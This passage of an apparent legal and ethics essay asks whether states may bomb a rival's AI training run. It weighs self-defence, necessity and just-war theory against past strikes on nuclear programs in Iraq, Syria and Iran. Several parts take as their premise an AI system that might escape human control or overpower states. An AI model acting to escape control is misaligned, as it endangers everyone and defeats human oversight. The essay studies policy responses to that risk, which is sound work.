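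But Brandis's formula requires an attacker who is clearly committed to attacking, and Bethlehem's list includes the probability of an attack. Both men had deliberate attacks in mind, not accidents. The timing is also doubtful, because a large training run takes weeks or months and an enemy can interrupt it on the last day as well as on the first. Unless the rival is about to hide its chips, or the system might become dangerous early in training, the last opportunity to act comes well after the run begins. A government that struck today would be acting months too soon even by this generous standard.

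The 2002 doctrine fits better because it allows force even when the timing of the harm is uncertain. But the Bush administration was writing about the "hostile acts" of adversaries, and a reckless experiment is not a hostile act. To cover loss of control over an AI, a government would have to widen a doctrine that most other governments already reject.

The legal position changes if the rival wants a monopoly. If its leaders had secretly decided to use the finished system to disable other countries' nuclear forces, and the spies had a copy of the plan, there would be a specific attack to defend against. A lawyer who accepts the last-window reading could then defend a strike late in training, provided that nothing short of force would work. A lawyer who requires the attack to be close in time would probably still object, because the weapon does not exist yet.

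### "An act of war"

MAIM's defenders want a rule that does not depend on finding such a plan. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that those words describe the state racing for dominance, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons and then destroy those rivals at will. Rivals would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence, and threatening to sabotage it could be a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

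This explains well why a government would be afraid, but it has problems as a statement of law, beginning with the phrase "act of war". The phrase comes from an older legal order in which, as Kearley notes, states needed no legal justification to start hostilities. The Charter replaced that freedom with a ban on force and an exception for armed attack. The examples in the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, such as invasions, bombardments and blockades, all involve armed force, and they do not include overtaking a rival, however quickly.

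Building weapons is not an armed attack either. The International Court held in the *Nicaragua* case that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted it. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026), which Schmitt co-wrote when the United States was threatening to attack Iran, applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. The *Q&A* points out that the United States could hit almost anyone with its own arsenal, and that this capability alone does not count as a threat of armed attack. It would also require a clear intention to use the weapon. Even Schmitt, a leading advocate of the last-window reading, does not think that a dangerous capability is enough.

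In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court did not say that fear for its survival gives a state the right to defend itself by force, though supporters of MAIM might cite the opinion for that claim. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. They were discussing which weapons a state may use once it already has a right to defend itself.

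Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change once security officials understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Early nuclear history gives them some support. Graham cites a 1946 report, co-written by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, which argued that "armed attack" now had to include certain steps towards dropping an atomic bomb. That December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a violation of atomic controls might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51.

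States never adopted those controls, and eighty years later most lawyers still do not regard preparing to build a bomb as an armed attack. The precedent also fits the draft treaty on superintelligence better than MAIM, because the Commission was considering a country that violated agreed controls, while Hendrycks and Khoja want a right to act when no agreement exists.

Other states could also use their principle against the United States. As evidence that AI companies plan to automate their research, they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Anthropic head's remark that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If seeking such an advantage is an act of war, a Chinese official could cite the same sentence to justify bombing data centers in Virginia. And a state that attacks on a mistaken theory of self-defence may itself have committed an armed attack,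 which would give its victim the right to use force in self-defence.

MAIM also depends on threats, and the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. According to Just Security, a threat of force is unlawful if it is effectively communicated, credible and coercive, and the force would have no legal basis. A deterrent must be credible and coercive to work. The ban might not cover a threat of sabotage too mild to count as force, but it would cover a threat to bomb.

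Using such threats to make rivals accept inspections could also leave the resulting treaty open to legal challenge. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. The bar is high, because the threat must leave the other side no meaningful choice, and the rule does not formally cover non-binding political deals. Still, a country that signed an inspection treaty under such a threat would have a respectable legal argument for abandoning it later.

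### Is there no choice of means?

Even a state that faces a real attacker may use force only if it has no reasonable alternative. Just Security makes two points about negotiations that apply well beyond Iran. A government that is still negotiating has evidently not concluded that talks are futile, so it cannot easily claim that force is necessary. If the talks fail, that does not create a right to attack, because the government must still meet all the other conditions for self-defence.

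After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, so Washington and Beijing now have more ways to talk about AI than they had a year earlier (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If the rival in the three-month case is China, this is the obvious place to begin. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts what China's own scientists are saying, which its top leaders may never have heard in full. Intelligence officers would worry about revealing their sources, but a government prepared to risk war to stop the run should be willing to accept that smaller risk.

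Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. These statements are vague and don't commit either country to cancel anything, but they give each leader something public to hold the other to. The Chinese government has just endorsed human control, so it would find it awkward to defend a run that its own experts think might escape that control.

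Chip controls put pressure on a program without physical damage. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing all access to such data centers would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more. Licensing could therefore delay the dangerous run if it relies on rented chips abroad. It would not affect chips the rival already has at home, and three months is a short time for a shortage to slow the program.

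Agreed limits on AI capability would address the danger most directly, but none exist. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies set limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but warned that this measure is easy to game (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two governments are unlikely to turn such a proposal into a verified agreement in three months.

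A cruder but much faster option is for the threatened government to offer to suspend its own largest training runs while inspectors from both sides look at the rival's plans. Its companies would lose money and perhaps their lead. But a state that has not made this offer still has a choice of means, and may be holding back for commercial reasons.

If the rival rejected the evidence, the inspectors and the mutual pause, and its training run was about to finish, force might be the only way left to stop it. The attacker would then meet the condition of necessity, but Article 51 also requires an armed attack, and there would not have been one.

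### The plea of necessity

Self-defence presupposes an attacker, so it is a poor fit for loss of control over an AI system. The law of state responsibility, which governs what happens when a state breaks an international obligation, contains a plea of necessity that requires no attacker. A state that pleads necessity argues that breaking the obligation was the only way to avert a grave peril. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters, but after other measures failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

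The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, puts the *Caroline* in the same category. Green quotes its 2001 remark that the affair "really involved the plea of necessity" and dated from a time when the law on force had a quite different basis. Article 25 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, finished that year, sets strict terms for the plea. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects, or of the international community as a whole. A state loses the plea if it helped cause the situation.

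The International Court applied nearly identical terms in 1997, after Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared damage to drinking water and wildlife. The judges said that a peril could be "imminent" even if it lay far in the future, as long as it was certain and inevitable. For a slow-moving danger, this standard is more permissive than any widely accepted reading of Article 51. Hungary still lost, because the damage was too uncertain, Hungary had other means of dealing with it, and it had helped create the situation it complained of.

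A government that bombed the training run would struggle on the same points. The peril is grave, but the rival's scientists say only that the system might escape. Bombing is not the only way to avert the peril while talks are possible. Losing a major data center and its staff would also seriously impair the rival's interests. And a country with its own frontier program has helped create the race that encourages such runs. A state with no AI industry would have a stronger plea of necessity because it has contributed much less to that race, but few such states could carry out the attack.

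Article 26 rules out most of the remaining uses of the necessity plea. No plea in this part of the law, including necessity, can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside even by agreement. The Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms, and Graham treats the Charter's ban on force in the same way. If necessity could excuse an invasion, the limits on self-defence would be worthless, because a state that failed to prove an imminent attack would plead necessity instead. Germany's chancellor made a similar argument in August 1914, when he told parliament that necessity knows no law and admitted that marching into Belgium broke international law.

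Some lawyers still think that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, so necessity might excuse a small use of force that falls short of aggression. The Commission left this question open when it discussed the plea in 1980. In 1999 Belgium offered necessity as a fallback defence of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on the argument. A government that disabled one building's power supply without hurting anyone might make the same argument. A missile strike on a working data center would be much harder to present as minor. Even if the plea succeeded, the state that acted might still have to pay for the damage, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

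## What do the attacks on nuclear programs show?

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking data centers. States have bombed nuclear sites during wars fought over other things, but attacks meant mainly to stop a program from maturing are much rarer. The clearest cases are Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026. Israel acted alone in Iraq and Syria, and the United States joined it in Iran. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons or was nearly as powerful as the United States or China. People have proposed such attacks on great powers, but nobody has carried one out.

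### Strikes considered but not made

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the Soviet Union to build its own, and he thought a war between two nuclear-armed sides would ruin civilization. For several years he argued that the Western powers should threaten Moscow with war, while they still had the monopoly, to make it accept an international authority to control atomic weapons. He hoped the Soviets would give way. Russell, who became a famous campaigner for nuclear disarmament, later denied having held this view, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview and added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

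This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning about a country that defies an AI ban. Both men would accept a war now to avoid a worse catastrophe later, and both arguments depend on that catastrophe being very likely. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and no nuclear war has followed in 77 years. The world may have been lucky, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so this doesn't prove that Russell misjudged the odds. But a war in the late 1940s would certainly have killed a great many people, mostly to prevent a nuclear war that hasn't happened.

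The American plans against China's nuclear program came closer to action. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed them from declassified records in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or at least accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but American officials went on to study air strikes, sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

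A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued against all of this in 1964. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little, and thought China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they kept the option open in case a war with China began for some other reason. China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood the program that the United States was considering bombing. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

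The case involves the same two countries as the CNAS study, with the United States again in the lead and afraid of losing its advantage. Kennedy's fear was reasonable given what he knew. China had fought American troops in Korea, and Mao had spoken lightly of nuclear war. The advisers who decided to wait could not know that relations would improve, but they saw that the attack would certainly do harm and that they could not be sure how much it would delay China's program.

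### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s and was finishing it outside Baghdad when Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel had never joined. Its government said that Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor to make plutonium for bombs to use against Israel. It also said that the reactor would soon start up, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was a last-window argument, meaning a claim that the chance to act would soon pass. It was unusually concrete because waiting would have made the same attack far more harmful to civilians.

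Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole IAEA inspection system, affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program, said Iraq deserved redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. It imposed no sanctions. The United States voted in favour and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning left room for a strike by a state that had exhausted them.

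In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi documents and interviews with the scientists involved to challenge many people's long-held view that the raid was a success, whatever its legality. She found that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building nuclear weapons but had no organised program to do so. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, with French engineers on site and inspectors visiting. After the raid Saddam committed far more money and people to a secret effort to enrich uranium, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

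There are good replies to this. Braut-Hegghammer herself found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. In "Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb" (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam was already talking in the late 1970s about how a bomb would help him fight Israel. He hoped it would deter Israel from using its own nuclear weapons while Arab armies fought a long conventional war. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force commander who had led the raid for making the American task easier. His reasoning was that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait.

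The two sets of findings are compatible. Saddam could have wanted a bomb all along and put serious resources into it only after Israel had humiliated him. But Cheney's argument depends on Iraq being able to divert plutonium from Osirak without the French or the inspectors noticing, which Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes doubtful. The raid probably delayed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another, which was harder to detect. A decade later, the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended the program. The inspectors found and dismantled important facilities that American bombers had missed because the Americans hadn't known what they were.

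### Al Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside of a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. They showed a nearly finished reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. Syria also belonged to the NPT but had not told the IAEA about the reactor. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they could not find the other plants such a program needs. Bush, who had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist, refused because of this doubt and suggested diplomacy. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September.

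Israel offered no justification, because it did not admit to the raid until 2018. Syria said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work, cleared the site and complained little, since protesting more would have drawn attention to what had stood there. Hardly any governments outside the region protested, and the Security Council did nothing. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding its evidence while inspectors could still have checked it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

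The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), a paper defending the later war on Iran, calls the raid a "legal blueprint" and takes the IAEA's finding as retrospective proof that the raid was lawful. The finding shows that Syria broke its agreement with the agency. But an undeclared reactor is not an armed attack, and the IAEA has no power to decide when states may use force.

Al Kibar is the best evidence that a strike can work. Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild, and it had no industry that could replace what North Korea had supplied. When the Islamic State group overran the area in 2014, there was no reactor for it to capture. President Assad also chose not to retaliate, and Israel's silence helped him do so without losing face.

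### Iran, June 2025

Iran's program was larger and mostly home-grown. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% U-235, well above what power stations need and a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked that day, and the visit never took place.

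Israel bombed nuclear sites, military bases and homes, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack on 21 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that Iran was not building a weapon, and a year later they still thought it had wanted only to reach the threshold of having one, according to CBS reporting carried in the Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*.

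Israel's lawyers and their supporters relied on two arguments. One was that an Iranian attack was imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends this argument. The other was that Israel and Iran were already at war. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research center, dates that war to April 2024 at the latest, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Iran fired more than 180 missiles that October, and in May 2025 the head of its army threatened another such attack. The article argues that a state in a continuing war need not show that each new strike responds to an imminent threat.

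Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, wrote within hours of the first strikes that they were almost certainly illegal. He argued that even if a state may act against an imminent attack, there was little evidence that Iran had committed itself to using a bomb it had not built. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, replied in the Israel Democracy Institute's *A new war or a new stage in an ongoing war*. They thought it reasonable to say that a war already existed, but held that Israel still had to show that its new attacks were necessary and proportionate.

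States divided mostly along political lines. The G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and most Arab governments, including Saudi Arabia, condemned the attack. Reuters reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. American military intelligence estimated in an early leaked assessment that it had delayed Iran's program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. But Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country could say for certain what had happened to the enriched uranium. Eight months after the bombing, the United States and Israel attacked again.

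### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the two countries bombed Tehran and many other places, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, its defence minister and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and other targets in five Gulf states, according to Just Security's collection on the war. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By the end of March nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D’Alessandra, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

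D'Alessandra sorts the American government's reasons for the attack into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime, and self-defence against threats including the nuclear program, Iran's missiles and its allied militias. She finds the humanitarian reason hard to believe because the killing of protesters had peaked a month before the strikes. She considers the threats real and persistent, but officials offered little evidence that any of them was imminent, and some of their statements contradicted their own intelligence.

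Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest official defence in April. He argued that the United States was defending itself and Israel in an armed conflict that had been going on for years, or at least since June 2025. Because that conflict had never ended, he argued, the February strikes did not start a war and needed no new justification. He denied that a state must keep reassessing necessity and proportionality during a conflict, but said the strikes would pass both tests anyway, given the scale of the Iranian threat.

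This argument has some merit. Britain and Germany hardly fought on land in the winter of 1939, and nobody thinks that either needed a new legal reason to resume in the spring. But those two countries had declared war and had not agreed to stop, whereas a ceasefire had held between Iran and its attackers for eight months. If a conflict can legally continue through such a long ceasefire, Iran could have launched a surprise attack on American bases in January and defended it on the same grounds. Cohen and Shany's version avoids this result because it requires whoever resumes the fighting to show why it was necessary to do so then.

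The Jerusalem Institute of Justice relies on imminence. It argues that the *Caroline* test is met once the technical chance to prevent a catastrophe is about to disappear, and that intelligence had shown Iran's "breakout capacity" was zero. Breakout normally means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Institute adds that two years of smaller attacks by Iran and its allies amounted to one continuing armed attack, and that the collapse of talks in February left no peaceful option.

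Even if its claim about breakout is right, the claim describes a capability, and Schmitt, who defends the last-window reading, requires more than that. The point about smaller attacks is stronger because those attacks had already happened. They could justify force to stop them, but it is much less clear that they could justify killing a head of state and bombing a whole country's military and nuclear infrastructure.

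Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason to call the threat to the United States imminent. He said Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would respond by hitting American bases. Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli law professor, examines this claim in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. The threat depended on an American ally attacking first, and the United States could have tried to remove it by persuading Israel to wait. If Rubio's reasoning were sound, any state could give its ally a right of self-defence by planning an attack.

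On 13 April more than 100 experts in international law published a letter in Just Security warning that the American strikes violated the UN Charter and might include war crimes. Four other lawyers, led by Geoffrey Corn, published a response three days later. Most specialists sided with the critics on the Charter. Cohen and Shany, who are more sympathetic to Israel's position than most, accept in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, also in Just Security, that international lawyers broadly agreed the operation was illegal.

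They were interested in why many governments reacted mildly or even with approval. They argue that dislike of Iran, friendship with the United States, and Iran's own unlawful attacks on its neighbours explain part of this, but they suspect a deeper dissatisfaction with the rules. They suggest that governments may be returning to the idea of force that is "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that an independent commission used about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Governments may instead be reviving an older right of self-preservation that overrides the law.

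Cohen and Shany have reservations about both ideas. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reject them outright in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, and warn that loosening the rules this way would probably make war a permanent scourge again. Jean-Baptiste Dudant, in Just Security's *Self-Preservation and the Erosion of International Law*, finds some recent government statements alarming but doesn't think they have revived a right of self-preservation.

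The law of self-defence covers the bombing of a dangerous AI program so poorly that "illegal but legitimate" is probably the most honest description the attacking government could give of its conduct. But that description was persuasive for Kosovo, to the extent that it was, because the emergency was visible and nineteen allied governments agreed about it. Governments do not agree about the danger from AI, so a state that called its attack legitimate would mostly be stating its own opinion.

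### What the bombing of Iran achieved

The fighting has not really stopped. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, while the United States promised to lift its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The two governments left the future of enrichment to later talks. Hussain (2026), in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, quotes analysts who saw this as the old bargain of nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. The truce broke down within two weeks.

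In November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that the American navy is blockading Iranian ports, and that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were non-negotiable. Iran had hit at least 15 commercial ships in two weeks, in the heaviest fighting since the summer, according to New York Times reporting relayed in the International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

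Iran's nuclear program has survived both campaigns but is much reduced. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that Iran still has its nuclear material. In November the IAEA reported regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps the enriched uranium. The agency still does not know the exact location of the plant it meant to visit in June 2025, or whether the plant contains any nuclear material. Before the bombing, it could count most of what Iran had.

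Iran may also want a bomb more than it did before the strikes. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) observes that the war may be strengthening Iran's case for building one. That would repeat the Iraqi pattern, but it is too early to tell. A defender of the strikes can fairly answer that Iran has not built a weapon, that most of its known centrifuges are gone, and that it would have to rebuild while watched by two countries willing to bomb it again. Trump told reporters in November that he would order another strike. On this view, a strike is the start of a policy of repeated bombing, and a government should weigh the consequences of the whole policy when it considers the first raid.

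### How far the comparison with AI holds

Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised in a treaty not to build nuclear weapons and had agreed to inspections. When Syria hid a reactor, or Iran failed to account for its uranium, other states could point to a specific breach, and an agency could confirm it. No country has made such a promise about AI. An attacker would have to accuse its target of doing something that is lawful everywhere and that the attacker's own companies may be doing too. The draft treaty containing *Article XII* would create such an obligation for the countries that joined it. Attacking before any treaty exists might also make one harder to reach, because a government whose data center has been bombed by another country will be reluctant to tell foreign inspectors where its other data centers are.

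Nuclear programs also have a threshold that outsiders can measure. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can weigh what a country has. Governments still disagreed about whether Iran meant to build a bomb with its stockpile. They would have less evidence about an AI program. Spies can estimate how many chips a data center holds, but there is no agreed number of chips or test score at which a system becomes able to escape control or overpower other states.

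The physical comparison at first seems better for attackers, because a large data center is as conspicuous and immovable as the Osirak reactor was, and its chips are scarce. But a trained model's weights are more like the enriched uranium at Isfahan, which was compact enough to be moved into a tunnel before the bombing, and weights are even easier to hide.

Neither Osirak nor Al Kibar was running when Israel destroyed it, so few people lost anything they used. A large data center, however, may be serving millions of customers when it is attacked. This concern is no longer only theoretical, since Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf during the 2026 war.

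No strike on a nuclear program with capable scientists has eliminated their knowledge. Iraq's scientists survived the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor and went to work on enrichment. Israel tried to remove this knowledge in 2025 by killing Iranian scientists, but Iran still has people who know how to build centrifuges. There are far more AI researchers than nuclear scientists, many of them publish their methods, and they move between competing companies. The strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor succeeded partly because Syria relied on North Korean experts, who could go home, whereas a country with a frontier AI program has its own.

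Delay might be worth more in AI than it was in Iraq. If researchers were close to finding a way to control very capable systems, an extra year could matter a great deal, and an attacker might accept leaving its rival slower but more determined, as happened in Iraq. This makes sense only if people use the year to work on control and the other frontier programs, including the attacker's own, also stop.

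The target's ability to retaliate also matters. Iran has no nuclear weapons and a much weaker air force than its attackers, yet it has closed one of the world's main shipping routes for much of the year. No state is known to have bombed another's nuclear weapons program after the other had a working bomb. American officials seriously considered attacking China's program before its first nuclear test in 1964, but not afterwards, and China now has hundreds of warheads. Past attacks on nuclear programs therefore include no successful precedent for an American strike on an AI program in China, the most likely target, or for a Chinese strike on one in the United States.

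### What the attacks establish as precedent

Customary international law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. A handful of raids by the same two countries is little evidence of general practice. The clearest statement of what other governments believed is still Resolution 487, which every member of the Security Council supported, including the United States, Israel's closest ally.

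Other governments' silence after Al Kibar is harder to interpret. They may have thought the raid lawful, or thought it unlawful but welcomed it. Because Israel did not ask them to accept a legal argument, their silence does not show that they accepted one. The Security Council's failure to condemn the attacks on Iran also proves little, because the United States could veto any resolution.

The attackers' statements in 2025 and 2026 may even support the traditional rule. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but claims an exception to it. Rubinstein, Rubio and the Israeli government all claimed to be answering an attack that was under way or imminent. None openly asserted a right to bomb a country because of what it might be able to do in a few years, a right that most proposals for striking AI programs depend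 on.

The ban on force is still at risk. An article in Just Security lists the strikes on Iran alongside the American seizure of Venezuela's president, attacks on suspected drug boats and threats to Greenland. If powerful states keep using force and others keep tolerating it, the ban will count for less, however governments officially explain their actions. So far, though, the attacks that other states have tolerated were on isolated governments that many already suspected of wanting a bomb. A strike on a commercial data center in China or the United States would hit a major trading partner of most countries, over a technology that their own citizens use every day.

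## Can a state that has attacked no one be a legitimate target?

A strike on a foreign AI program would probably be illegal, but an illegal act can still be morally right. To justify the strike morally, the attacker would first need a just cause, and a state that is only building AI doesn't seem to have wronged anybody. Jurists and philosophers have argued for four centuries over whether a state's ambitions or preparations can give others just cause to attack it. They have said much less about carelessness, which is the main charge against a state that risks losing control of AI.

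### Fear of a growing power

In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues that dread of a neighbour's increasing strength is not a just ground for war. Before going to war, a state needs "moral Certainty", roughly the confidence a careful person would want before doing something grave, that its neighbour has both sufficient forces and "a full Intention to injure us". Liberty Fund reprints the passage in *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*.

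Grotius reasoned from what one person may do to another. In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he allows a man to strike first at an assailant who seizes a weapon, apparently intending to kill him. But the danger must be immediate, and fear of what someone might intend is not enough. He cites a Roman author's remark that a gladiator must kill or be killed, but that people in ordinary life are not forced to injure others to avoid being injured themselves. Even a man who discovers a plot to poison him may not kill the plotter, because he can turn to the law.

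A threatened state usually has no court or police force to turn to. Grotius knew this and wrote that war begins where the power of law ceases, but in the same chapter he ruled out attacking a state solely because it was becoming more powerful.

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a state's growing power alone gives nobody a right to attack it. But if a rising state has already shown itself to be unjust, greedy or domineering, its neighbours may demand guarantees, and they may act on a reasonable presumption when waiting for certainty would be too dangerous. Vattel compared their position to that of a man in a forest who sees a stranger aim a musket at him and need not wait for the shot to be sure of the stranger's intent. His main historical case was the alliance that fought Louis XIV of France over the Spanish succession, in a war that killed hundreds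 of thousands of people. Vattel sympathised with the allies, but admitted that it later appeared they had been too suspicious.

A lead in AI is a kind of growing strength, so Grotius would not accept it as a cause for war, and Vattel would want evidence of bad character as well. Vattel would also require the frightened state to ask for guarantees, such as inspections, before doing anything else. Neither was writing about a state that might destroy everyone by accident.

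### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), looked for a position between Vattel and the *Caroline* formula. He allows a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that another state has a manifest intent to injure it, is preparing actively enough to make that intent a positive danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer requires current signs of hostility and actual preparation for war, rather than the past ambitions and growing power that Vattel considered.

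He rejects purely preventive war because of the soldiers it would kill. In his view, an army massed for attack serves an aggressive intention, but soldiers who may or may not pose a distant danger are doing legitimate work. A state that kills them has made war on people who were not threatening it.

Walzer does not count boastful speeches or insults as threats. He also excludes the military build-up of an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks a limit that the parties have agreed on formally or tacitly. Mobilizations, alliances and blockades may count, depending on the circumstances.

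Walzer's example is the Six-Day War. In May 1967, Egypt massed troops in Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the war. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long, so delay would have left Israel open to attack at any time. He concludes that Israel was entitled to strike first even though an Egyptian attack was probably not imminent. His general rule is that a state facing threats of war may use force when failing to do so would seriously risk its territory or political independence.

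The rule allows force well before an attack, but only against those who intend harm. It could cover an AI program whose owners mean to subjugate other countries, even if the system is unfinished, but it can't cover a program whose owners intend no harm.

### The people who would be killed

Walzer treats states somewhat like individuals, each with its own right to defend itself. Since the 1990s, philosophers often called revisionists have objected that it is people, not states, who suffer in war, and that the ethics of war must start from their rights. If the revisionists are right, a government's dangerous policy does not by itself permit anyone to kill the people it governs.

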